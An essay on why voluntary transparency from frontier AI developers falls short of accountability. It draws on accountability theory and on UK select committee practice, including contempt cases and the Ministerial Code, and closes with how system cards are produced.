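# Transparency and enforceable accountability as grounds for trusting AI developers

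## What transparency, accountability and trust mean

Transparency and accountability can each give outsiders a reason to trust a powerful organisation. An organisation is transparent when it makes information about its conduct available to others, whether or not anyone can act on it. It is accountable when it must explain that conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, regulator or auditor, that can question the organisation, judge its conduct and bring about consequences. The two words are often used as synonyms.

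The difference matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They publish a good deal about their work and say that this openness should earn trust. A system card accompanies an AI model and reports its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's standing statement of which model abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted without authorisation. These documents vary in how much they cover, and developers mostly write them themselves. It is unclear what they can achieve when nobody outside the company can make it answer questions, check the answers and penalise it for bad ones.

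Suppose a developer releases a model with a system card, and in the card the company writes that the model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack. A newspaper prints the figure. Now suppose that a legislative committee calls in the company's head of safety to discuss the same figure. A member asks how many requests there were, who wrote them, whether an earlier version of the model did worse, and who decided that 98 per cent was good enough. The head of safety answers the first few questions and slides past the last one. The member asks it again, and then asks for the minutes of the meeting. Every sentence in the card may be true, and the company may have nothing to hide. The hearing can still bring out things that the card did not, because the company did not choose the questions. (How hard a committee can press depends on its legal powers.)

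### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens sought a definition of accountability narrow enough for a researcher to tell whether a given official or agency is accountable. Under his definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition applies fairly easily to companies.

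The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a manager or a journalist. The forum need not be the source of the actor's power. Bovens counts a parliament as a forum when it calls a minister to account for authority it delegated, but he also counts a court, which did not appoint the people who appear before it. The definition can therefore apply to AI companies, even though no electorate or legislature gave them their power.

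Giving an account usually goes through stages. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct, with data on results or procedures and, after a failure, with reasons as well. The forum then questions the actor, and can challenge both the information and the conduct. Next it passes judgement, for example by approving the annual accounts or denouncing a policy. Consequences may follow, and Bovens defines these broadly. They include fines and criminal penalties, but also a call for a minister's resignation, a veto, and the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption in a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and Bovens treats the damage that the publicity did to her image and career as a consequence in its own right. The forum doesn't have to impose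 the consequence itself. An audit office, for example, typically exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

A safety report that a company publishes voluntarily informs its readers, and a good one also provides some explanation. But to be accountable, the company has to justify its conduct, which here means its decision to release a model with the reported test scores. The scores describe only the model, and a developer can write a very long report about them that includes very little about the decision.

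The rest of the definition fits such a report badly. Bovens requires an actor to feel obliged to come forward. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor free to give whatever account it likes does not qualify. The account must also be addressed to a specific forum, which distinguishes it from propaganda and ordinary public information. A company has no duty to answer questions from readers of its system card, and a reader who judges the company harshly cannot make it respond. Bovens therefore concludes that transparency "is not enough to constitute accountability". Transparency can give a forum the information it needs, but somebody still has to create the forum.

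A defender of voluntary reporting could fairly object that Bovens's own examples are looser than this. If a journalist can be a forum and bad publicity can be a consequence, then a company that loses customers after the press harshly criticises its safety report has arguably been through the whole process. I think this is right only for faults that journalists and customers know about, and they often know little. Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the example of firms that make computer networking equipment, which cannot refuse outside testing because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. Buyers discover a bad hotspot by using it, but hardly any will learn from their own use that a language model gives useful help to someone building a weapon. For faults of that kind, customers depend largely on what the developer chooses to report, and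 they cannot punish omissions they do not know about. Kun thought that neither market pressure nor law was yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable, though legislators have since added to the law.

A company can call itself accountable even if no one can hold it to account, because the word has two senses. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An organisation has the virtue if it is open and fair and takes its responsibilities seriously. The mechanism is an arrangement under which a forum can hold the organisation to account. The virtue sense is popular and vague. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick, who found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, and found that most of those bills barely used it after the title. A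 company that calls itself accountable may be describing its character truthfully, but people disagree about what the virtue requires, and outsiders have difficulty testing for it. They can much more easily check whether some body can question the company and act on the answers.

### Does accountability need a sanction?

The political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability into answerability and enforcement in *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, the Spanish version of a chapter first published in English in 1999. Answerability is the duty to inform a forum, explain oneself and answer its questions. Enforcement is the forum's capacity to impose consequences for a bad or missing answer. The distinction is useful because one often exists without the other. A committee may be able to summon executives but not punish them, while investors can punish a company overnight by selling its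 shares, without asking it anything.

Scholars disagree about whether answerability alone counts as accountability. For Schedler, information, justification and punishment are matters of degree, and an exchange can still be an act of accountability when one or even two of them are missing. Bovens is stricter, and holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The sanction only has to be possible. An actor who expects a bad verdict will often change course in advance, so even a penalty that no forum ever imposes may affect behaviour.

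Staffan Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, agrees that there must be a sanction but ties it to something narrower. Lindberg, also a political scientist, finds five conditions that nearly all the literature shares:

1. There is an agent who is to give an account.
2. There is an area of responsibility that the account covers.
3. There is a principal to whom the agent gives it.
4. The principal has the right to demand information and justification.
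5. The principal has the right to sanction an agent who fails to provide them.

Under the fifth condition, the penalty is for silence and evasion. A principal may also have the right to punish the decision itself, which gives it more leverage, but Lindberg thinks accountability can exist without that right. Ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, are the main example. They typically cannot punish an agency for what it did, but they can take it to court if it refuses to supply information. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up after apartheid, worked in a somewhat similar way. It could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes to perpetrators who made a full disclosure, while those who held back could still be prosecuted.

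In *Mapping accountability*, Lindberg (2013) harshly criticizes Bovens and the "Utrecht School" for reinventing the wheel and misreading "sanction" as meaning only punishment. Bovens had avoided the word partly because he thought it sounded formal and would exclude ombudsmen, but Lindberg uses it and still includes them. Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, and I would not give it much weight.

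The disagreement about what the penalty is for is more substantive. Suppose a law only fines AI developers for withholding or falsifying safety information. A developer could tell a regulator that its new model is dangerous, answer every follow-up question, release the model anyway and pay nothing. Under Lindberg's definition, that developer has been accountable. Kun's model of AI accountability allows a sanction either for refusing to answer or for the judgement that follows, so Kun would presumably want more. Which arrangement is adequate depends on what people want from it. If voters, buyers and legislators have other ways to act and mainly lack reliable information, penalties for withholding or falsifying it might be most of what they need. Someone who wants to prevent a release needs a forum that can punish or block it.

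Bovens, Lindberg and Kun agree about the case with no sanction of any kind. Lindberg writes that decision-makers are then "holding themselves to account only as much as they like", which fairly describes purely voluntary disclosure. Lindberg also objects to Schedler's relaxed attitude, arguing that if a relationship can lack one defining feature of accountability and still qualify, it is hard to say why it could not lack two or three. A voluntary safety report typically lacks all three of questioning, judgement and sanction.

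Lindberg's account also requires that a forum have a standard to judge by and evidence it can verify, though this requirement tends to get less attention. A safety framework partly supplies the standard, because the developer has written down in advance what it will do and others can compare that with what it did. But the developer also chose the standard and usually holds most of the evidence.

### Trust and trustworthiness

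The United Nations' *Accountability* page quotes Thomas Paine's remark that a body of men accountable to nobody "ought not to be trusted by anybody". Paine was writing about who deserves trust, which is different from who receives it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill built an argument on this difference in *A Question of Trust*, the BBC Reith Lectures of 2002.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the party that others rely on. In O'Neill's later work, a party is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Trust is the attitude of the people who rely on it, and they can err by trusting a fraud or by refusing to trust an honest expert. O'Neill therefore thinks it is a mistake to try to increase trust in general. The trust worth having is warranted trust, which people and institutions receive roughly in proportion to how much they deserve it.

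O'Neill argues that more disclosure need not produce well-placed trust. Deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and publication removes only secrecy, since a person can publish a misleading account as easily as a true one. People who know that outsiders will read what they write also become guarded, so references and official reports turn bland. And a large amount of unsorted information confuses readers unless they can assess it. In O'Neill's view, well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, in which people ask questions, listen to the answers, check some of them, and trust or withhold trust accordingly.

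Disclosure by AI developers can lead readers to trust the wrong company when they cannot check what is reported. If one company reports every failure it found in testing, and another looked less hard and reports few, readers may well trust the second company more. Both companies then have a reason to look less hard next time.

O'Neill does not simply call for tougher enforcement, though. In the same lectures, O'Neill argues that the accountability regimes governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities used targets and performance indicators that distort professional work and spread suspicion. Some forms of accountability could therefore make warranted trust harder to achieve. Under O'Neill's alternative, "intelligent accountability", institutions give an account of their work to people with enough independence, time and experience to assess it, which is closer to an expert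 inspection or a serious hearing than to a compliance checklist.

Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, identify a conflict between two goals of AI policy. Policymakers often want transparency because they expect it to promote trust in AI, and so lead people to accept and adopt the technology. Accountability, by contrast, aims to control how organisations use AI. A government that wants both has to weigh rules that constrain developers against its hopes for wider uptake. Selective openness can even work against accountability if it gives users a false sense of security.

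### Communication and scrutiny

Transparency can mean different things depending on who decides what outsiders see. In the literal sense, outsiders can examine the material itself, such as minutes, datasets or correspondence. In the other sense, the organisation keeps the material private and describes it to them. Under pressure to be more open, the European Central Bank argued in its annual reports that transparency included structuring information so that the public could understand it and explaining how the bank interpreted its mandate. Some of this is reasonable, but it left the bank to decide what to explain and how.

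This second kind of openness is communication, in which the speaker chooses the content, timing and audience. Scrutiny is an examination in which the questioner sets the questions and can test the answers and follow up on them. Access to original documents makes scrutiny much easier, but someone still has to examine them.

Rules for AI have moved towards treating transparency as communication. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined transparency in its ethics guidelines as including traceability, explainability and communication. The draft EU AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results, and to supply instructions covering such things as accuracy, limitations and human oversight. A developer could meet much of this by writing a manual and attaching some statistics, while keeping the system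 itself closed. The draft also provided for a public database of high-risk systems, which developers would fill in.

Explainable AI, a family of methods for making a model's outputs intelligible, is a technical version of the same shift. Many of these methods build a second, simpler model that approximates the first and offer it as the explanation. The simpler model may use different inputs from the original, so it can be easy to understand but give the wrong reasons for the original's output. Engineers who can inspect both models may find it useful, but an outsider who sees only the explanation has to trust the company that produced it to have made it accurate.

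There are still decent arguments for communication. Most people could do nothing with a large model's source code or its billions of numerical weights. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets or private data, and it can help tax cheats game a system that selects people for audit. But disclosure can be useful even if most people cannot interpret it, because journalists, academics and regulators can, and they can warn the public about problems. When a company withholds the system, they have to reconstruct its behaviour from outside, which is slower and less certain. The worry about gaming is serious in some cases, but weaker where the system measures the right thing. Someone who "games" a credit score by paying off an overdraft, for example, has become a better credit risk.

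The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when people affected by a system get neither access to it nor a proper explanation. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Families faced financial ruin, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. When people challenged the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

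Opening the system up might not have settled the matter, though. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that the ideal of transparency rests on the doubtful assumption that seeing inside a system amounts to knowing how it behaves and being able to govern it. An algorithmic system consists of people, data, institutions and code that affect one another, so an observer can examine any one of these fully and still not understand what they do together. Aula and Erkkilä give the example of a fully transparent algorithm that goes wrong only because of the particular data and setting in which an organisation uses it. Ananny and Crawford add that visibility does little when the people who can see inside a system have no power to change anything, and that an organisation can hide important information by disclosing it among a large volume of other material.

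If a developer published a system card with every test result, along with the model's weights, outsiders would learn a great deal about the model. But they might learn little about how it will behave once millions of people have connected it to their email and their company's software, or about what the developer's managers knew when they approved it. To find out what the managers knew, someone has to be able to question them. Questioning them well takes expertise and time, and a committee that has neither, or that doesn't want to use its powers, may learn no more than what was in the press release.

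## How parliaments make ministers and witnesses answer

The UK House of Commons claims the right to question almost anyone in the country, but its methods work much better on government ministers than on private individuals and companies. Ministers need the House's support to pass laws and keep their jobs, while company executives usually need nothing from it, and several witnesses have taken advantage of that over the past fifteen years.

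### The minister's duty to answer

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to Parliament for everything their department does, including the work of officials the minister has never met. The political scientists Meg Russell and Lisa James point out in *Parliamentary scrutiny* that the Commons can remove a British government from office by withdrawing its confidence. A government with a large majority is unlikely to lose such a vote, so in practice the duty to answer also depends on written rules and daily questioning.

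The Prime Minister sets out the rules for ministers in the *Ministerial Code*. The October 2025 version requires ministers to give Parliament accurate information and correct any inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity. They may refuse information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should expect to offer their resignation. The Commons passed the core of these rules as a resolution in March 1997, so a Prime Minister cannot abolish them just by rewriting the Code.

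The duty to correct keeps ministers answerable for a statement after they have made it. If an MP discovers that a figure was wrong, the minister has to correct it in front of the same people, and a minister who knowingly lets the error stand is misleading Parliament on purpose. Boris Johnson gave up his seat over a question of this kind. The Commons asked its Privileges Committee, which investigates offences against the House, whether he had misled MPs about breaches of lockdown rules in Downing Street. He announced his resignation as an MP on 9 June 2023, after receiving a draft of the committee's findings, according to the Institute for Government's *Privileges Committee investigation into Boris Johnson*.

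In most cases, though, the Prime Minister decides whether a minister has broken the Code and what should happen next. The options short of dismissal include a public apology and the loss of some salary. MPs can embarrass a minister badly, but the penalty is up to the Prime Minister, who chose the minister and has a stake in the minister's success.

A less well-known arrangement records who made a decision. The head of each department is also its accounting officer, who answers personally to a committee of MPs, the Public Accounts Committee, for how the department spends money. If a minister wants to do something the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the officer objects in writing, and the minister can proceed only by giving a written instruction. The papers then go to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the public audit office, so the committee can see who objected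 and who overruled them. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a safety chief's written objection to a release and the chief executive's signed order to proceed, with copies to an outside auditor.

MPs ask most of their everyday questions in writing. They can submit up to 20 written questions each sitting day, and the government answered 80,810 in 2025, according to the Commons Procedure Committee (2026). Oral questions let an MP follow up on the spot, but there are far fewer slots. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative shadow minister, complained that only 3 of his last 87 oral questions had come up (Self, *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions*, 2026). MPs can also propose an urgent question in the morning. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, can select up to two a day, and a minister must then come and respond (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Code*, 2025).

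The duty to reply does not guarantee a useful reply. The Conservative MP Neil O'Brien collected evasive written answers in *Labour's war on transparency*, a partisan but heavily quoted article. In one example, an MP asked whether a minister would publish some guidance to departments, and the minister answered that there were "no plans to publish this guidance", which gave neither a decision nor a reason. The Procedure Committee evidently saw a wider problem, because it wanted the government to tell departments never to withhold from an MP what they would have to release to a member of the public under freedom of information law. An MP who gets a bad written answer can only submit another question and wait, whereas members at a committee hearing can follow up immediately.

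### One inquiry from complaint to reply

In 2025 the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, a select committee (a cross-party group of MPs that investigates a subject and reports on it), examined how telling Parliament something differs from telling the press. Under the *Ministerial Code*, ministers should make the most important policy announcements to Parliament first when it is in session. In May the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, complained to the committee that they kept going to the media instead. His complaint, published as *Letter from the Speaker of the House of Commons* (2025), gave examples including an immigration white paper, the trade deal with the United States and changes to prison sentencing.

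The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee opened an inquiry and called for evidence by 11 July, asking whether the Code set out clearly enough what MPs should expect and whether ministers were following it. Sir Laurie Magnus, the Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards, replied that he dealt with the conduct of individual ministers and left collective decisions of the government to Parliament, and that any sanction was for the Prime Minister to decide (Magnus, 2025, *Letter from Sir Laurie Magnus CBE, Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards*). So nobody outside the government could penalise a breach of this rule, and the committee could only ask questions.

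On 16 July the committee questioned Lucy Powell, then Leader of the House of Commons, the cabinet minister who manages the government's business there. The transcript, *Ministerial Statements and the Ministerial Code* (2025), begins with the chair, Simon Hoare, reading out a passage in praise of the rule that ministers should make important announcements to Parliament first. He asked who had said it, and Powell correctly guessed that she had. She said she still agreed with every word. When Hoare asked what had changed, she said that nothing had and that the government brought important announcements to the House "where possible", and he asked what would make it impossible.

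Powell also cited the government's 192 oral statements in 170 sitting days, against 72 in 101 days in the previous session under the Conservatives. Westminster Brief's *Ministerial Code* (2025) records that she had given MPs an earlier version of this comparison in May, when she answered an urgent question in the chamber. In committee, unlike in a press release, MPs could challenge the comparison. Hoare objected that new governments always have more to announce. Peter Lamb, an MP from Powell's own party, said that the total was beside the point, because the rule concerned the most important announcements and the relevant figure was the share of those that Parliament heard first. Powell did not supply that figure. When Luke Taylor, a Liberal Democrat, repeated the committee's question, she said again that the trend was upward, and Taylor interrupted to say that this was not the question.

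Hoare then went through the cases one at a time. Powell had a decent defence on the trade deal, since the American president's availability had set the timing. On tuition fees, she said the House had heard first, apart from a leak. The justice secretary had used a press conference to disclose the decision to change the rules for recalling prisoners, and Powell said of this: "On that occasion, we fell short." She said the justice secretary had not understood how significant the decision was. When Hoare asked Taylor whether he had finished, Taylor said he had not, but that this was the best he was going to get.

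Journalists can question a minister at a press conference, but the minister picks the subject and the day, and can leave when the questions get uncomfortable. Reporters cannot bring a cabinet colleague back two months later to go through the decision alongside six others, and the colleague would not have to respond to their conclusions.

The committee's report of 9 January 2026, *Ministerial Statements and the Ministerial Code*, concluded that the rule was sound but that governments of both parties had regularly faced accusations of breaking it. The MPs accepted that nobody could define "most important" rigidly. They wanted the Code to say "must" instead of "should", and they wanted ministers who had to announce something elsewhere first to come to the House as soon as possible and explain why. Otherwise, they said, the government should rewrite the rule in consultation with MPs. In the committee's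 announcement, *Government must comply with Ministerial Code or rewrite it*, Hoare complained that the Speaker would reprimand a minister, the minister would apologise, and the same breach would happen again a few weeks later.

The government replied in June 2026, almost five months after the report. According to a summary of its reply to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, it agreed to broaden the wording on accountability and partly accepted that ministers should explain exceptions. It rejected the word "must", and it rejected any role for Parliament in rewriting the Code because the Code belonged to the Prime Minister.

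This is a fairly ordinary result. The committee got one clear admission and made the government defend each refusal in writing, but it could not make ministers keep the rule. It did establish the government's position, which any MP can now quote if a minister again briefs a newspaper before Parliament.

### Witnesses who can stay away

Select committees may also call people outside government. The Commons gives them the power to "send for persons, papers and records", though they usually just invite witnesses. Invitations have been enough for the House of Lords, one of whose representatives told MPs that no Lords committee had needed "draconian threats" to hear from the people it wanted (transcript published by UK Parliament). The formal power matters for the few who refuse, and for witnesses who turn up and lie. In *Will they come when you do call for them?*, the former Commons clerk Paul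 Evans (2021) wrote that Parliament claimed unlimited power to compel anyone within its jurisdiction to give evidence, but had no way to enforce the claim against someone who defied it.

For a while the claim alone was enough to get witnesses to attend. In July 2011 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted to question Rupert Murdoch and his son James about phone hacking at one of their newspapers, the *News of the World*. Rupert Murdoch declined the proposed date and James offered a later one. The committee issued a formal summons, and both men agreed to come and gave evidence on 19 July, so the committee never had to enforce the summons.

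The same scandal showed what can happen to witnesses who mislead a committee. In April 2012 the committee said it believed that three witnesses from News International, the Murdochs' British newspaper company, had lied to it in 2009–10 about how common hacking was. The Commons referred the matter to its privileges committee, which waited for several court cases to finish. In 2016 that committee concluded that two of the three had deliberately misled MPs, and in October the House formally reprimanded, or "admonished", the two, more than six years after they gave evidence.

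In 2018 the committee's successor, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wanted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to give evidence to its inquiry into fake news. He refused, according to LBC's *Rich and powerful witnesses should not be able to avoid giving evidence*. Facebook sent other executives. Parliament cannot compel people outside Britain to attend, so Zuckerberg could ignore the committee as long as he stayed out of the country, as the head of any American AI company could today.

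The committee was more successful in getting Facebook's documents, because a man who had them came to London. Ted Kramer ran Six4Three, a small American app developer that was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal company papers through the lawsuit. A Californian court had sealed them. In November 2018 the committee's chair, Damian Collins, learned that Kramer was in town and sent the Serjeant at Arms, the official responsible for order in the Commons, to demand the papers. Kramer handed them over after a warning that he risked a fine or imprisonment, and the committee published a large selection that December. The Commons had not imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth century, but Kramer could not rule it out. The committee got evidence that Facebook would never have volunteered, but it did so by pressuring a visitor to hand over papers that a court in his own country had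 sealed.

The same inquiry invited Dominic Cummings to answer allegations against Vote Leave, the Brexit campaign he had directed. He declined, then refused a formal order to attend. The Commons itself then ordered him to attend, the first such order in nearly a century, and he ignored that too. In March 2019 the Privileges Committee found him in contempt of Parliament, meaning he had obstructed its work. The House admonished him on 2 April, but less than four months later he became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser.

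Cummings said he had offered to give evidence on oath and MPs had ignored the offer, according to the BBC's *Vote Leave's Dominic Cummings 'in contempt of Parliament'*. So he objected to the terms of the questioning, and perhaps not to questioning itself. In October 2026 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's inquiry *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026). But a witness who sets the terms turns scrutiny back into communication, and the Commons could only admonish Cummings for doing so. The law professor David Howarth told the Privileges Committee, in *Enforcing against Contempts of Parliament a modest proposal*, that admonishment was not an effective deterrent.

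A finding of contempt can matter more to an organisation that depends on public money. In September 2025 the ombudsman for public services sent MPs two critical reports about the Charity Commission, the government body that regulates charities, and the Commission went to court over their release to MPs. The House made sure it received the reports and found the Commission in contempt, and the High Court dismissed the case. In *Charity Commission Board must take responsibility for 'staggering' decision*, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee noted that the Commission had accepted the court's decision, and called for a fundamental change in its culture. It is hard to tell whether the Commission backed down more because of the contempt finding or because it lost in court.

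### Attempts to give the power teeth

After the phone-hacking case, the Commons asked its Privileges Committee how to deal with contempt. By the time the committee reported in May 2021, the Cummings affair had made the weakness public. The committee rejected doing nothing because it thought that would amount to giving up the power to deal with contempt. It also rejected reviving the House's old right to punish people directly, which it thought would look like an empty gesture after a decade of failures. It proposed a new law instead, with a draft bill making it a criminal offence to ignore a committee's summons. Courts could impose a fine or a prison sentence, according to the announcement on Wired-Gov.

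The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg disliked the idea of MPs cross-examining people under threat of prison, with juries deciding whether a political body had good reasons for asking. Alex Horne, a barrister who had worked for Parliament, thought committees would do better to spend their time on ministers and public agencies than on chasing one reluctant individual. Trying witnesses in court could also conflict with the Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from questioning what Parliament does, because a judge would have to ask whether the committee had behaved fairly.

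Evans thought that these fears were exaggerated. The legislatures of Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand already had statutory powers of enforcement, and none had seen a run of oppressive summonses. The committee also suggested that it might have to approve each summons in advance, and Evans proposed that the Speaker check the reasons before any case went to court. Evans took the lack of prosecutions elsewhere as a sign that the threat worked. That is plausible, but it may also mean that nobody was willing to use the power. The point about ministers' time is stronger, but it only counts against frequent use, not against summoning the rare witness who holds information that no minister has.

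The draft offence did not cover lying. A witness who lies on oath to a committee already commits perjury under laws of 1871 and 1911, but committees rarely use the oath and nobody has ever been prosecuted under these provisions. To try such a case, a court would have to examine what MPs and witnesses said in committee, which would conflict with the Bill of Rights. The Committee of Privileges published revised proposals in June 2022 as part of its *Select Committees and Contempts* inquiry, and the government replied that October. The inquiry closed in May 2024, and no new offence had become law.

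The US Congress has most of what the British committee asked for. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. If the witness refuses, the committee votes on contempt, the full House votes on whether to refer the case to the Justice Department, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months for defying the committee that investigated the January 2021 attack on the Capitol (Goba, *Clinton fails to show for Epstein deposition, threatened with contempt of Congress*). Congress also swears in witnesses much more often than Parliament does, and American law punishes deliberate lies to a congressional investigation even when the witness is not under oath. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to this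 crime in 2018.

Rozenberg's worry about politics has more force in Washington, where the majority party has real powers to compel witnesses and can choose whom to use them on. In January 2026 the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, moved to hold Bill Clinton in contempt for missing a deposition about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Clinton's lawyers called the subpoena a ploy to embarrass political rivals, and Comer replied that Democrats had voted for it too. But the decision to prosecute would have fallen to the Trump administration, according to Roll Call's *House panel to seek contempt of Congress against Bill Clinton* (2026), and the committee's leading Democrat said that Republicans would not support a subpoena for Bannon on the same subject.

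### How much committees change

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, of University College London's Constitution Unit, tried to measure what select committees achieve. With Commons committee staff, they studied seven committees that each shadowed a government department between 1997 and 2010. They also interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*, a summary by the study's funder, select committees probably produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in those years, with almost 40,000 recommendations and conclusions, about 19,000 of them for central government. Only around a fifth of recommendations concerned flagship policies, and around 40 per cent asked for a small change at most.

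Select committees cannot order governments to adopt their recommendations, but governments implemented a third of those that called for a significant change of policy, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*. That is a respectable rate, though it may overstate the committees' influence, because they sometimes recommend what a department was already inclined to do.

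Benton and Russell thought that the committees' main influence might instead come from the "fear" in the second article's title. Ministers and senior officials increasingly asked themselves how a decision would look if a committee examined it, and presumably dropped some bad ideas as a result. Counting recommendations misses this effect. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with insiders, who may like to think that the system keeps them honest, but the mechanism is believable. It can work without a formal penalty, but officials must expect that they will have to attend and answer, because those who can safely decline an invitation have much less reason to consider how they would defend a decision.

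Committees can examine only a tiny share of what a government does, so they need some way to choose. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by sampling an agency's work, reading its documents and holding regular hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, then respond to the complaints. Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that relying on alarms was sensible because other people do most of the monitoring and legislators can spend their time on problems that have already been found.

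Legislators also have less flattering reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. Patrolling is dull work that wins few votes, while alarms produce headlines, as Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) points out. Alarms also work only for faults that outsiders can notice, a weakness they share with customer pressure on AI companies. The accounting officer's written objection partly solves this problem, because it gives an insider a duty to report faults in writing and sends the report to an auditor. Where no insider has such a duty, legislators have to look for hidden faults themselves.

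### Theatre and overload

A preference for alarms and headlines feeds the complaint that hearings are theatre, in which MPs perform for the cameras, witnesses rehearse with lawyers, and few people read the resulting report. Select committee chairs are also asking whether the system works. In its *Core Tasks of Select Committees* inquiry, which held hearings on 3 December 2026, the Liaison Committee is considering whether committees need different procedures or changes to parliamentary privilege. Head Topics' *UK Select Committees Form New Liaison Sub-Committee to Examine Their Own Operations* summarised a press account of one session in which critics mocked the idea of a committee on committees. The account still described making ministers face questions in public as the main value of committees.

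Some of the theatre in hearings is useful. The fear that Benton and Russell described depends on an audience, because an official has less to lose from a poor answer in private. A hearing also puts a witness's account on the public record at a known date. When the truth about phone hacking came out, MPs could compare it with the transcripts of what News International witnesses had told them in 2009–10 and show that they had been misled, although a critic could reasonably have called those hearings a waste at the time. The criticism that hearings are theatre is more convincing when MPs do not understand the subject, because a confident witness can fill the time. More expert staff would help, and Hannah White of the Institute for Government told the Liaison inquiry that Parliament should expand the unit that supports committees.

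The opposite complaint is that there is too much accountability. Scholars call it accountability overload when demands for explanations become so numerous or contradictory that meeting them distorts the work itself. Officials then avoid risks and choose whatever is easiest to defend, a complaint close to O'Neill's about targets in schools and hospitals. There are some signs of this in Britain. Interviewees for the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* said that committees and departments too often treated each other as "the enemy", and the researchers found the relationship between the Ministry of Defence and its committee particularly unproductive. In March 2026 ministers complained that consultation and reporting duties were slowing decisions, and the Cabinet Office's *Ministers rip up consultation culture* cited a pilot that found 131 requirements to consult in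 10 pieces of legislation. That is a high number, although ministers have an obvious interest in making the complaint, and a duty to consult is different from a duty to answer MPs.

When written questions overload the government, a few MPs often seem to be responsible for much of the load. The number of questions doubled between 2024 and 2025. Each costs the government an average of £219 to answer, for a total of £17.7 million in 2025. That is a trivial part of public spending, but drafting the replies is a burden on officials. Seven MPs submitted more than half of the nearly 6,500 questions that arrived over the summer recess of 2026, when no limit applied. The Procedure Committee proposed a cap of 70 per MP for a recess of that length, and the government agreed in November. Obese-Jecty accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny".

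The accusation about the cap looks weak, since 70 questions over a summer is plenty for most purposes and the daily limit of 20 would stay. Obese-Jecty also complained that answers avoid the question and that some take months, which a cap cannot fix. Fewer questions might give officials time to write better answers, but ministers might also keep evading the ones they receive. The Procedure Committee seems to have recognised this, because it also asked for a public dashboard, updated monthly, showing how well each department answers.

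## What AI developers publish and what readers can check

AI developers decide what to test, what to report and when to report it, and they don't face daily questioning as British ministers do. Outsiders have to work with what developers release. Researchers have still learned a fair amount by scoring this material, comparing companies and tracking changes in wording between versions. They have found many claims about what models can do and how safe they are, but much less information that a reader could use to check those claims.

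### How a system card comes about

System cards grew out of model cards, which researchers proposed in 2018 as short documents explaining what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later extended the idea to whole systems, arguing that risk depends on the data and the product as well as the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a typical system card covers the system's intended use, model, data, test results, and known limitations and biases.

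Companies fill in this outline differently. OpenAI's cards describe a model's abilities and limits, the safety tests before and after release, and some tests by outside groups. Anthropic's cards report the tests that its safety framework requires, along with long sections on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Google publishes model cards, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and many of Meta's 22 system cards explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. There is no standard format, so if one company reports a test and another doesn't, readers often cannot tell whether the second skipped it or ran it and left out the result.

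The developer's own staff run most of the tests, and outsiders do not always know which staff. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Before this response, OpenAI had not named the executive in charge of this work.

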